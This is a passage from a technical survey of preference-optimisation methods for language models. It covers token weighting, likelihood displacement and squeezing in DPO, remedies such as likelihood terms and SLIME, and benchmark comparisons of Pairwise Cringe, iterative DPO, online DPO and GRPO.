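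Dutulescu and colleagues used GAW-PO to train a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on about 209,000 preference pairs, then tested it on eleven benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning, code and question answering. It averaged 41.99, compared with 41.02 for DPO and 39.86 before preference training. However, GAW-PO's learning rate was five times DPO's. With equal learning rates, the two methods had similar results at the higher values of β, including the 0.1 used in the main comparison.

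The methods' results diverged when β was small, which lets the model move further from the reference model. DPO did best at a β of about 0.02, but the model trained with it lost nearly all its ability at 0.002. GAW-PO kept improving as β decreased and reached 47.82 at 0.002, higher than DPO's best result.

Two control runs at β = 0.002 tested how much of this stability depends on choosing the right tokens. Giving every rejected token the same weight of 0.489, the average of GAW-PO's weights, scored 45.73. Random weights scored 44.46. Most of the improvement therefore came from roughly halving the penalty, and the choice of tokens added another 2.1 points. More than half of those points came from one programming test, HumanEval+, where GAW-PO scored 75.4% and the uniform weight scored 62.4%.

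Halving the penalty may help so much because it discourages likelihood displacement, such as when the preferred response's log-probability falls by 5 and the rejected one's falls by 10. With a weight of 0.489 on the rejected response, that shift barely changes the loss, because 0.489 × 10 is slightly less than 5. The updates to the shared opening, "Mars" and "has", also no longer cancel. These tokens are pushed up with a weight of 1 and down with about half of that, so they receive some ordinary training.

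The weights come from the model before preference training and stay fixed during training. Computing them took 63 GPU-hours, about one and a half times as long as a training run, but developers can reuse them.

### Masking frequent tokens

Saini and colleagues use a rule that needs much less computation. They count the tokens in 4,000 training pairs and give zero weight to the log-ratio of every token that makes up more than 0.2% of the text, in both preferred and rejected responses. This excludes about 50 tokens, mostly words such as "the" and "of", punctuation and formatting marks. They remain in the text as context for later tokens.

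The rationale for masking common tokens is that they fill much of both responses without distinguishing them. With the Llama 3 vocabulary, the masked tokens made up 36% of the text in held-out responses. To test how well these tokens predict quality, Saini and colleagues gave a reward model only the common tokens from each response. It agreed with the human preference 51.7% of the time, barely better than chance. It agreed 61.4% of the time when the common tokens were removed, and 67.8% when given complete responses.

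On AlpacaEval 2.0, masking raised the length-controlled win rate from 50.4% to 53.1% for Llama 3 8B Instruct and from 49.7% to 52.8% for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. Gains of this size could come partly from changes in answer length. The result is also sensitive to the number of tokens masked. On the Llama model, masking about 25 tokens gave 48.2% and about 100 gave 42.7%, both worse than masking none. Masking 50 random tokens gave 50.2%, but this is a weak comparison because most tokens in a large vocabulary rarely occur.

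A fixed list can also remove the tokens that distinguish two answers. In an analysis of three vocabularies, the masks included the digits 1 to 4. In the Mars example, such a mask would give no weight to the "2" and the "3", which are the only difference between the answers. DPO would still act on "Phobos" and "Deimos".

*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the weights depend on the text. It asks the model which response is better and gives more weight to tokens that receive more attention from the model's one-word verdict. The weights sum to the response's length. This takes two extra passes through the model per pair, and the method scored up to four points higher than SimPO on AlpacaEval. The tokens with the highest average weights were mostly words such as "Yes", "No", "True" and "False". These can decide whether an answer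 is right, but attention is only indirect evidence of what made a response worse.

### Supporting uncertain preferred tokens: TAB-PO

TAB-PO leaves the rejected tokens alone and gives extra support to preferred ones. Fodeh and colleagues designed it for extracting information from text into a fixed format, where a preferred and a rejected answer may differ in one label among hundreds of tokens of punctuation and field names. In SciERC, a set of scientific abstracts, only about 13% of the tokens in a correct answer determine whether it is right. They built most of the rejected answers from mistakes the fine-tuned model made on validation data.

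The method adds a term to the DPO loss:

L = L_DPO + λ · (average of −log π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t) over preferred tokens with probability below 0.87)

This term is ordinary next-token training on the tokens the model is unsure of, with λ = 0.5. It includes uncertain tokens in the shared opening, which DPO cannot train. Confident tokens would have contributed little to training anyway, so the threshold has a larger effect by reducing the number of tokens in the average. If 10 of 200 tokens fall below the threshold, each has a weight of 1/10 instead of 1/200.

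Fodeh and colleagues tested TAB-PO on six models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. On SciERC, it raised F1 by an average of 5.8 points over supervised fine-tuning. F1 combines the share of extracted items that are correct with the share of correct items found. The gains were largest on the hardest parts of the task. For Llama 3.1 8B, F1 for relations between terms was 50.6 after supervised fine-tuning, 51.1 after DPO and 56.6 after TAB-PO. Across SciERC and PV-Miner, a set of messages between patients and clinicians, TAB-PO beat the best of six other preference methods in 39 of 42 comparisons.

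Setting the threshold too low can hurt performance. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on PV-Miner, lowering it from 0.87 to 0.25 cut F1 for the main labels from 80.5 to 61.6, below the 74.8 of plain DPO, which has no supporting term. The averaging may be the cause, because when only one or two very unlikely tokens qualify, they receive the full weight of the term. Raising the threshold from 0.87 to 0.95 changed F1 by only 0.2 points.

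## Where the removed probability goes

A model's probabilities for all possible responses to a prompt sum to one, so whatever a penalty takes from one response must go to others. A margin loss such as DPO compares only y_w and y_l, and the response that gains can be neither of them. Suppose training changes a model's probabilities for one prompt like this:

| Response | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
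| Preferred, y_w | 30% | 15% |
| Dispreferred, y_l | 20% | 2% |
| A third response | 40% | 75% |
| All others | 10% | 8% |

The preferred response was 1.5 times as likely as the dispreferred one and is now 7.5 times as likely, so the DPO loss with β = 0.1 has fallen from 0.69 to 0.62. But the model now writes the preferred response half as often, and most of its probability has moved to a response that annotators never compared with any other. The loss does not depend on how good or safe that response is.

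*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) named this effect likelihood displacement. The paper calls it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as y_w, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

### One prompt, one token

Several groups had already noticed that DPO often makes preferred responses less likely. One explanation, which *MaPPO* (2025) attributes to a 2024 analysis by Rafailov and others, begins with supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses, which trains the reference model to write similar text. If the preferred responses resemble the reference model's own samples closely enough, their average log-ratio is −KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), which is never positive, so any change to the policy lowers their average log-likelihood. Other explanations were limited model capacity, or interference between many training examples and tokens.

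Razin and colleagues removed most of these causes. They used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, and the model replies with a single token. They briefly fine-tuned the model on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on one prompt at a time. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | Probability of preferred token | Gaining tokens with a different meaning |
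|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | – |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma 2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | – |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | – |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

Training a model to prefer "Yes" to "No" moved the probability to harmless variants such as lower-case "yes". But training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" made it more likely to answer "Yes". This also happened in models that had skipped the fine-tuning, so the KL argument can't fully explain it.

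DPO can lower the preferred token's probability because the logits of all tokens depend on the same hidden vector h, which represents the text so far. The network's last layer computes each token's logit as the inner product of h and a vector for that token, W_z. A DPO step moves h in the direction W_w − W_l, which changes the logit of every token in the vocabulary. If the step changed only the logits of the preferred and dispreferred tokens, it would raise the first and lower the second, and the preferred token would always gain probability.

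A made-up example with two-dimensional vectors shows how "Yes" can gain. Let the first coordinate separate agreement from disagreement. "No" and "Never" share it, so it cancels in the difference, which is (0, 2). Suppose a training step moves h by half of that:

| Token | Vector | Change in logit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (−3, 1) | +1 | 60% | 42% |
| Never | (−3, −1) | −1 | 10% | 1% |
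| Yes | (3, 2) | +2 | 30% | 57% |

Both tokens express disagreement, so the pair contains no information about agreement. Training therefore moves h in the direction of their other differences, and "Yes" lies further in that direction than "No". Real training also changes the token vectors, which by itself favours "No", so the outcome depends on which effect is larger. Razin and colleagues proved that the preferred token loses more probability when the inner product of W_w and W_l is larger, and when other likely tokens align more closely with W_w − W_l.

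### Similar pairs, and refusal training that reduced refusals

For responses of many tokens, the hidden vectors matter too. Let H_w be the sum of the hidden vectors at every position of the preferred response, and H_l the same sum for the dispreferred one. Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity from their analysis, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES = ⟨H_w, H_l⟩ − ‖H_w‖²

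Pairs with higher scores should cause more displacement. Researchers tested this by ranking the pairs in two preference datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, and running DPO on sets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. On UltraFeedback, ranking the sets by score gave the same order as ranking them by displacement. Preferred responses became much less likely after training on the highest-scoring set and somewhat more likely after training on the lowest-scoring one. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which an earlier paper had suggested as a warning sign, barely predicted displacement.

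The score partly reflects length. Hidden vectors for different responses nearly always have a positive inner product, so a longer dispreferred response adds more positive terms to the score. In high-scoring pairs, the dispreferred response is often longer than the preferred one.

DPO has improved many models at following instructions, so Razin and colleagues infer that displacement is often benign in that setting. It was harmful in their main experiment, which concerned safety. They had Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, both already trained to follow instructions and moderately safe, each write two responses to every unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred to non-refusals, and a reward model broke ties.

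Training on these pairs was meant only to make the models refuse. But on the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar falls on test prompts. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses had been refusals, so most of the data resembled "No over Never". When DPO lowered the probability of one refusal, the probability of the other fell too, and compliance became more likely.

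Pairs of two non-refusals also did harm, since training on either kind of pair alone lowered the refusal rate. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, the refusal rate rose. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more lowered the rate again. Discarding 85% of a dataset is a large loss, though in this case most of the discarded pairs were of little use for learning to refuse.

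### Pushing down a response that is already unlikely

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe another route by which preferred responses lose probability, which they call the squeezing effect. It comes from softmax. Gradient ascent on an unwanted token raises every other logit in proportion to that token's current probability, so the favourite gets by far the largest push. Take a vocabulary of four tokens and one step of size 1 against the rarest:

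| Token | Before | Change in logit | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite | 80% | +0.80 | 89.0% |
| Second | 15% | +0.15 | 8.7% |
| Third | 4% | +0.04 | 2.1% |
| Unwanted | 1% | −0.99 | 0.2% |

The unwanted token could lose at most one percentage point, but the most likely token gained nine, nearly all from the two unpenalised tokens. The second token's logit rose, but the most likely token's logit rose more, so only the most likely token gained probability after normalisation.

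Ren and Sutherland prove for a simple classifier that the penalised option always loses probability and the most likely of the other options always gains it. They also find that this effect is stronger when the distribution is already concentrated and when the penalised option is already unlikely. Both conditions are common in off-policy DPO, where another model or a person wrote the responses. They use this to explain the advantage of on-policy training, since a response the model has just sampled usually has a fairly high probability. However, displacement was severe in the refusal experiment even though the models had written their own pairs, so using fresh samples is not enough to prevent it.

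To look for squeezing in language models, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the likelihood of several kinds of response during training, including paraphrases of the preferred and dispreferred responses and unrelated sentences. Under DPO, every kind they tracked became less likely. To find where the probability had gone, they added up the log-probability of the model's most likely token at each position in the preferred response. This total rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data. Supervised fine-tuning had raised the log-probability of the preferred responses themselves more slowly, from −130 to −90.

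The rise is good evidence that the model's predictions became more concentrated. It doesn't show that any particular response became more probable, because the most probable tokens at successive positions need not form a sentence. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration explains why models sometimes repeat phrases after long DPO training. The measurement is consistent with that explanation but doesn't establish it.

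The one-step argument also has a gap, which Razin and colleagues pointed out. If DPO's two pushes act on the same logits, the changes to all other tokens cancel, and nothing is squeezed. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, accepts this and instead attributes the squeezing to later tokens, where the two responses have different contexts and the pushes no longer fully cancel.

Ren checked this with a toy model that predicts each of 16 tokens from the one before. Training on random positive sequences alone flattened its predictions, since each update raised the probability of a different token. Adding equally long random negative sequences made the predictions more peaked, because repeated negative updates in the same context keep moving probability to whichever token is already most likely. Squeezing therefore explains how damage builds up over long, dissimilar responses. It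 should cancel in the one-token experiments, whose results are explained by the geometry of the token vectors.

*SPS* (2026) extends the argument from tokens to whole sequences in reinforcement learning. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) applies it to models that take images as well as text. It traces the problem to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model would hardly ever write, and finds that DPO's weight does not suppress their gradient enough. The weight starts at the same value for every pair, however improbable the rejected response.

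### Measuring the negative half of the update separately

Tracking likelihoods during DPO can't separate the effect of raising y_w from that of lowering y_l. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, found a way to do it. They let training finish and collect the final model's answers to prompts outside the training set. Then they go back to earlier checkpoints and ask whether each half of the update was moving the model towards those answers. With L_end as the ordinary next-token loss on the final answers, the score for any part L of the training loss is

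δ = ∇L_end · ∇L

A positive δ means that a small step on L also makes the final answers more likely. Because gradients add, the δ values for the two halves of L sum to the δ for L as a whole. In checks on DPO and PPO, δ matched the actual effect of a single step almost perfectly.

| Method | Prompts | Half that raises likelihood | Half that lowers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | Rephrased questions about forgotten authors | – | Towards the final answers |
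| DPO | Like the training data | Towards | No clear effect |
| DPO | From another dataset | Towards, later away | Away, later towards |
| PPO | From another dataset | Towards | Away |
| GRPO | Held-out tasks | Towards | Away |

NPO's penalty moved the models towards their final answers throughout training, although its direction matched the direction of those answers less closely as training went on. In DPO, the negative half of the update did this only late in training, and only for prompts from a different dataset. In PPO and GRPO, the negative half consistently opposed the positive half. In PPO the two nearly cancelled, leaving the whole update almost at right angles to the direction of the final answers.

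Wang and colleagues suggest that the negative half of PPO keeps the model exploring alternatives. The scores are consistent with this but don't establish it, because we can't tell from them whether the alternatives were any better. When Wang and colleagues ran DPO on pairs newly sampled from the policy, the two halves swapped roles just as they had with fixed pairs, so fresh samples alone don't explain the difference between DPO and PPO.

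An update with a negative score isn't necessarily harmful. In DPO, removing the negative half early in training lowered the win rate, and so did removing the positive half late in training, even though each half was moving the model away from the final answers at the time. Wang and colleagues conclude that each half restrains the other. The late test is weak evidence for this, because removing the positive half leaves only penalisation, which would be expected to harm the model anyway.

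They then turned the pattern into a training schedule for DPO:

L = 2(1 − λ_t) · L⁺ + 2λ_t · L⁻

L⁺ is the half of the loss that raises the probability of y_w, and L⁻ is the half that lowers the probability of y_l, each with DPO's usual weight. λ_t starts at 0 and then rises steadily to 1. Keeping it at ½ would give ordinary DPO. GPT-5.5 compared each trained model's answers to the AlpacaEval instructions with those of the same model after supervised fine-tuning. Qwen3 1.7B won 72.1% of the time with ordinary DPO and between 83.6% and 87.9% with alternative schedules. Llama 3 8B won 67.1% of the time with ordinary DPO and between 69.5% and 77.5% with the alternatives.

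These are large gains, but the win rates are not adjusted for length, so longer answers may account for part of them. The schedule is also hard to reconcile with the removal tests, because it leaves out the negative half at first, which is when it was useful in those tests. A simpler reading is that the model benefits from learning good answers before it learns to avoid bad ones.

For PPO and GRPO, Wang and colleagues multiplied the negative half by a varying factor and again reported better scores in every setting. The selected factors make these results hard to interpret. For one GRPO model, the factor never fell more than 0.1% below its normal value, so the improvement is more likely due to chance than to the change. In another setting, the best schedule strengthened the negative half by up to 80%.

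### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to add a likelihood term on the preferred response:

L = L_DPO − λ log π_θ(y_w|x)

In the example that opened this section, halving the probability of y_w raises the added term by 0.69λ but lowers the DPO loss by only 0.08, so the shift increases the total loss when λ is above about 0.11. Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization uses a term of this kind, and TAB-PO restricts it to uncertain tokens. In the refusal experiment, adding the term prevented the fall in refusals, but filtering the data by CHES score raised the refusal rate further. That makes sense because the term discourages lowering the probability of y_w but does not make a pair of two refusals more informative.

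Ren and Sutherland's remedy looks perverse. Before DPO, they fine-tune the model on the dispreferred responses as well as the preferred ones, so that y_l is no longer improbable when the penalty arrives. The likelihood of the model's favourite tokens then dropped at the start of DPO and afterwards rose more slowly than usual. Two AI judges compared the resulting answers with those from the ordinary pipeline:

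| Passes of DPO | Win rate, ChatGPT as judge | Win rate, Claude 3 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

The model starts slightly worse, as expected after imitating bad answers, and ends up better. The judges disagree a good deal about how much better.

Other methods weaken the downward push on the probability of y_l, the rejected response. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) does so only once that response has become very unlikely, on the grounds that most rejected responses are still useful for training before then. MaPPO weakens the push using prior knowledge about the responses.

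Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, go further and push rejected tokens back up when they become too rare. Their loss needs no reference model and has three parts:

L_w = −λ_w · (average log-probability per token of y_w)

L_l = λ_l · average over tokens of y_l of [softplus(−log p_t − δ)]^2.5

L_dist = max(0, m_h − M̄) · σ(−κ(M̄ − m_s))

L_w is the likelihood term again. In L_l, p_t is the probability of a rejected token, softplus(z) is log(1 + e^z), and δ is 1.25. Before the weight λ_l of 0.1 is applied, the loss is 0.04 for a rejected token with probability 0.9, 2.1 for one with probability 0.1 and 21 for one with probability 0.01, which puts a soft floor under the probability of rejected tokens. L_dist widens the average margin per token, M̄. Its sigmoid weakens the push around m_s = 1, and the push stops completely once M̄ reaches m_h = 1.5.

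Afanasyev and Iov trained three small models on UltraFeedback. In each cell below, the first number is the score on MT-Bench, where an AI judge marks answers out of 10, and the second is the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests.

| Training | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 4.56 / 7.5% | 5.40 / 32.1% | 4.71 / 7.6% |
| DPO | 4.92 / 11.1% | 5.30 / 39.0% | 5.15 / 11.8% |
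| SimPO | 4.22 / 7.6% | 5.72 / 25.8% | 5.03 / 0.7% |
| SLIME | 5.49 / 9.7% | 5.93 / 39.8% | 6.15 / 13.1% |

SLIME had the best MT-Bench score with all three models. On Arena-Hard, its scores were within the margin of error of DPO's, though nominally lower with Llama. DPO and SimPO each ran with a single setting, so better tuning might narrow the gaps.

In ablations on the Gemma model, removing the likelihood term lowered the MT-Bench score the most, from 6.15 to 5.21. Removing the floor lowered it to 5.74, but changing the floor's exponent from 2.5 to 2 had nearly the same effect (5.76), and changing it to 3 had a slightly larger one (5.66). The benefit of the floor is therefore hard to distinguish from noise between runs. Afanasyev and Iov also infer from SimPO's poor scores that it had made good responses less likely, but they report no likelihoods that would confirm this.

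### What this implies for unlikelihood and Cringe training

Unlikelihood and binary Cringe training normally include a full-strength likelihood term on good text, which is the most direct remedy for good text losing probability. If an unlikelihood penalty with α = 1 were applied to whole responses in the opening example, cutting the probability of y_l from 20% to 2% would reduce the penalty by 0.20, but halving the probability of y_w would add 0.69 to the likelihood loss. The total loss would rise, so training would discourage the change. This is only a calculation, but it suggests that both methods should be less prone than DPO to making their positive examples unlikely.

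The likelihood term raises the probability of only the good text in the training data, so other good text can still become less likely. Li and colleagues' penalty on contradictions also lowered the probability of some consistent sentences. BlenderBot 3 often became incoherent when its data lacked suitable replacements for unsafe replies.

In theory, Pairwise Cringe behaves much like DPO with a modest likelihood term added, so it probably carries some risk of displacement. The risk is higher than for the binary version because the pairwise gate also weakens the likelihood term.

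The two penalties should also differ in how much they squeeze probability towards the favourite. The unlikelihood penalty changes the logits in the same proportions as gradient ascent, so in the four-token example it would still lift the favourite to about 89% by the time the unwanted token had fallen to 0.2%. The harm is limited because the push weakens as the unwanted token becomes less likely. A single step of size 1 against a token with a probability of 1% moves the favourite only from 80.0% to 80.1%.

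The Cringe loss samples its alternative token, which changes how the removed probability is shared out. It picks the favourite most often, but the push is weak when the favourite is already far ahead of the unwanted token. Rarer alternatives are picked less often but get a stronger push each time. With all three other tokens as candidates, the average upward push divides almost evenly, at 36%, 34% and 29%. By the time the unwanted token had fallen to 0.2%, the favourite would be at about 81% instead of 89%. In a real vocabulary, tokens outside the top five would get no such push.

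Shared weights could undo this advantage. At a single position, the Cringe loss raises one token's logit relative to another's, so it moves the hidden vector along W_pos − W_neg, exactly as DPO does for a pair of one-token responses. The alternative token is sampled from the model's own top predictions, which often resemble the unwanted token. If the unwanted token is "Never" and the alternative is "No", this is the same update that made "Yes" more likely in Razin and colleagues' experiment. It is an open question whether the likelihood term on good text is enough to prevent this, and repeating the one-prompt experiment with the Cringe loss would answer it with little compute. FTPO guards against the problem more directly by penalising changes in the other logits.

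## Results against DPO, PPO and binary losses on instruction-following benchmarks

The main evidence for Pairwise Cringe is an AlpacaFarm experiment that Xu and colleagues published in December 2023. They trained the benchmark's LLaMA 7B model on 10,000 human-labelled pairs, and simulated annotators compared its answers with Davinci003's.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 11.3% |
| SFT, 10,000 demonstrations | 36.7% |
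| SFT, 52,000 demonstrations | 39.2% |
| Binary Cringe | 47.7% |
| PPO | 48.5% |
| DPO | 50.2% |
| Pairwise Cringe | 54.7% |

The top three figures come from Dubois and colleagues, and the other four are averages over three random seeds. All four preference methods improved the model far more than extra demonstrations did. Pairwise Cringe scored 4.5 points higher than DPO, but both Cringe models had two rounds of training and DPO had only one.

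### Separating the loss from the second round

For the second round, the model from the first round generated four responses to each of AlpacaFarm's 20,000 unlabelled instructions. The benchmark's reward model scored them, and the best and worst became a new preference pair. Training then started again from the SFT model, using both the old and new pairs. The procedure does not depend on the Cringe loss, so Xu and colleagues also applied it to DPO and called the result Iterative DPO.

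| Loss | One round | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Binary Cringe | 45.9% | 47.7% |
| Pairwise Cringe with a hard gate | 47.8% | 49.9% |
| DPO | 50.2% | 53.6% |
| Pairwise Cringe | 52.0% | 54.7% |

A second round raises DPO from 50.2% to 53.6%, and switching to Pairwise Cringe then adds 1.1 points. Switching the loss first adds 1.8 points, and the second round then adds 2.7. The loss therefore accounts for between 1.1 and 1.8 points of the 4.5-point lead over one round of DPO, and the extra round accounts for the rest.

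Pairwise Cringe compares more favourably with binary Cringe, leading it by 6.1 points after one round and 7.0 after two. Binary Cringe scored lower after two rounds than DPO did after one. Both Cringe versions train on the same human-labelled pairs and use the same token-level penalty, so the gate must account for most of the difference between them.

Like the two-round methods, PPO uses the reward model and the 20,000 unlabelled instructions, so it is more comparable to Iterative DPO than to ordinary DPO. PPO scored 5.1 points below Iterative DPO and 6.2 below Pairwise Cringe.

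### How firm the AlpacaFarm ranking is

With 805 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/805), or about 1.8 points. If two models' errors were independent, the standard error of their difference would be 2.5 points, though the true figure is probably somewhat lower because every model answers the same prompts and the scores average three seeds. Even so, the leads of 1.1 and 1.8 points over DPO could easily be due to chance, while the leads of 6 and 7 points over binary Cringe probably are not.

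Xu and colleagues evaluated the PPO model that Dubois and colleagues had released with AlpacaFarm and did not train one themselves, so the gap between PPO and the other methods may reflect tuning as much as the algorithm.

The researchers tuned their own method, using a different penalty weight α and gate width τ in each round. For the hard gate, they moved the threshold from −10 to 10. The paper mentions no separate validation set for these choices, and it compares some settings by their AlpacaFarm win rates. With a gate threshold of 0 in the first round, for example, Pairwise Cringe would have led DPO by only 0.7 points. The appendix lists no value of β for DPO, the main competitor, so it is unclear how carefully they tuned that method.

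It is also unclear how much answer length affected the results, because AlpacaFarm's win rate does not correct for length and the paper reports no lengths. The gate and the selection of responses by reward both tend to favour longer answers, and the SFT model's answers were far shorter than the 300-token limit, which left room for longer ones.

Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment with preference labels from AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators in place of human ones:

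| Training | Rounds | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n sampling | – | 45.0% |
| Binary Cringe | 1 | 45.6% |
| PPO | – | 46.8% |
| DPO | 1 | 46.8% |
| Pairwise Cringe | 1 | 50.6% |
| Pairwise Cringe | 2 | 54.5% |

Best-of-n sampling draws several responses from the SFT model and keeps the one with the highest reward. With simulated labels, Pairwise Cringe was 3.8 points ahead of DPO after one round, twice its lead with human labels. But the DPO, PPO and best-of-n figures here are single-seed results from Dubois and colleagues, so the gap reflects a different research group as well as a different loss. The table also has no Iterative DPO result to compare with the 54.5%. The more useful finding is that Pairwise Cringe did about as well with simulated labels as with human ones once it had a second round.

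### More rounds: Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization

A second round of training helped DPO and Pairwise Cringe more than the choice between them did, so later work at Meta concentrated on repeated rounds. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) applied repeated rounds of DPO to GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. GSM8K tests reasoning rather than general instruction-following, but the study included a control that the AlpacaFarm experiment lacked.

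Training started from Llama 2 70B Chat. In each round, the current model wrote 30 solutions to every training problem, and a program compared the final answers with the known ones. Each problem gave up to ten pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution. The loss was DPO's, with β = 0.1, plus the likelihood term that counters displacement, here averaged over the tokens of the correct solution and given a weight of 1. Each round continued from the previous round's model and used that model as the reference. Updating the reference resets DPO's gate to 0.5 for every new pair, so a model that has already changed a lot can keep learning at full strength. Xu and colleagues, by contrast, went back to the SFT model before each round.

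| Training | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| SFT on human-written solutions | 63.5% |
| SFT on preferred solutions | 65.2% |
| DPO, one round | 61.8% |
| DPO with likelihood term, one round | 73.1% |
| The same, with twice as many pairs | 74.8% |
| DPO with likelihood term, two rounds | 78.0% |
| Three rounds | 81.1% |
| Four rounds | 81.6% |

A second round adds more data as well as new responses. To separate the two effects, Pang and colleagues doubled the number of pairs in a single round. This added 1.7 points, compared with 4.9 for a second round, so responses from the updated model helped more than extra responses from the original one. The two setups used the same amount of data but may have differed in the number of training steps, which could explain part of the gap.

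The likelihood term made an even larger difference, 11.3 points in the first round. Without it, the log-probability of the correct solutions fell during training. Starting DPO from a model that had already learned to imitate the correct solutions did not help (60.3%). Imitation alone raised the log-probability of the incorrect solutions nearly as much as that of the correct ones. The two kinds of solution share most of their text, and their log-probabilities separated only when training penalised the incorrect ones.

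The gains then shrank each round, to half a point in the fourth. Pang and colleagues suspect that the model can learn only so much from the same set of problems. These results also rely on a program that can check whether answers are correct. On AlpacaFarm, a reward model had to supply the new labels instead, and its errors can accumulate over many rounds.

### Online DPO and GRPO

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how often the responses need to be renewed in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They compared DPO with GRPO, a relative of PPO that scores each response against others to the same prompt. They did not include the Cringe loss, although the group included three of the four people who had developed Pairwise Cringe.

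Their experiments use one copy of the model to write responses and train another. Every s updates, the writing copy is refreshed with the current weights. Offline DPO never refreshes it, so all the responses come from the starting model. Online DPO refreshes it after every update, and "semi-online" DPO uses intervals in between. For instruction-following, the prompts came from real conversations with ChatGPT, and a reward model picked the best and worst response for each DPO pair. They trained separate models for mathematics, where a program checked the answers.

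The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, scores on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as the judge, and accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3% | 27.8 | 47.4% |
| Offline DPO | 53.2% | 38.2 | 53.7% |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | – | – | 58.9% |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 81.6% | 43.0 | 57.2% |
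| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | 78.7% | 49.8 | – |
| Online DPO, s = 1 | 83.1% | 50.4 | 58.7% |
| GRPO | 75.2% | 54.3 | 58.1% |

Refreshing the training responses raised DPO's win rate on AlpacaEval by 30 points, far more than changing the loss did in any of these comparisons. Refreshing them every ten updates gave nearly the same win rate as refreshing them after each one, and on mathematics tasks, every hundred updates was often enough. Refreshing less often is useful in practice because the copy of the model that generates responses can produce all the responses for an interval in parallel.

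Online DPO scored eight points higher than GRPO on AlpacaEval and four points lower on Arena-Hard, and the two were level on MATH500. On this evidence, the 2023 gap between PPO and the DPO-like methods on AlpacaFarm is a poor guide to how DPO compares with reinforcement learning when both train on newly generated responses and the same group tunes both.

The high AlpacaEval scores call for some caution, because online DPO's win rate dropped from 83.1% to 62.8% when GPT-4o judged the same comparison. Answers also grew longer during online training because the reward model scored longer answers higher. Lanchantin and colleagues tried to limit this by choosing the checkpoint with the best reward after adjusting for length.

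The model trained on conversations alone gained a lot on AlpacaEval, but its accuracy on MATH500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on conversational and mathematical prompts together avoided this drop. The resulting model reached 57.3% on MATH500 and won 65.6% of its AlpacaEval comparisons with GPT-4o as the judge, slightly more than the conversation-only model.

Unlike Pang and colleagues, Lanchantin and colleagues gained nothing from adding a likelihood term in their mathematics runs. The log-probability of the preferred responses had not fallen much in those runs, so the term had little to correct. Sudden divergence during DPO training was a bigger problem, and they reduced it by raising Adam's epsilon, a small constant that keeps the optimiser from taking large steps when gradients are close to zero.

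### DPO with Penalization

New responses can help even without a reward model to label them. DPO with Penalization, the method that Sun proposed in June 2026, penalises the reference model's greedy answers, which nobody has rated, while M is negative. (The paper's abbreviation for the method also belongs to DPO-Positive, a different method from 2024.)

The table extends the earlier comparison of penalties with raw win rates, answer lengths, a second model and two competing methods, SimPO and AlphaDPO. AlphaDPO adjusts SimPO's target margin for each pair. All scores are from AlpacaEval 2.0.

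| Model | Training | Raw win rate | Length-controlled | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | DPO | 39.49% | 41.84% | 1,909 |
| Llama 3 8B | SimPO | 37.65% | 44.01% | 1,763 |
| Llama 3 8B | AlphaDPO | 33.05% | 41.48% | 1,675 |
| Llama 3 8B | DPO + unlikelihood | 40.07% | 41.36% | 1,948 |
| Llama 3 8B | DPO + NPO | 42.76% | 43.94% | 1,960 |
| Llama 3 8B | DPO + SimNPO | 47.57% | 46.35% | 2,057 |
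| Gemma 2 9B | DPO | 70.40% | 66.90% | 1,900 |
| Gemma 2 9B | SimPO | 66.12% | 73.08% | 1,754 |
| Gemma 2 9B | AlphaDPO | 65.32% | 74.90% | 1,682 |
| Gemma 2 9B | DPO + SimNPO | 73.76% | 78.22% | 1,970 |

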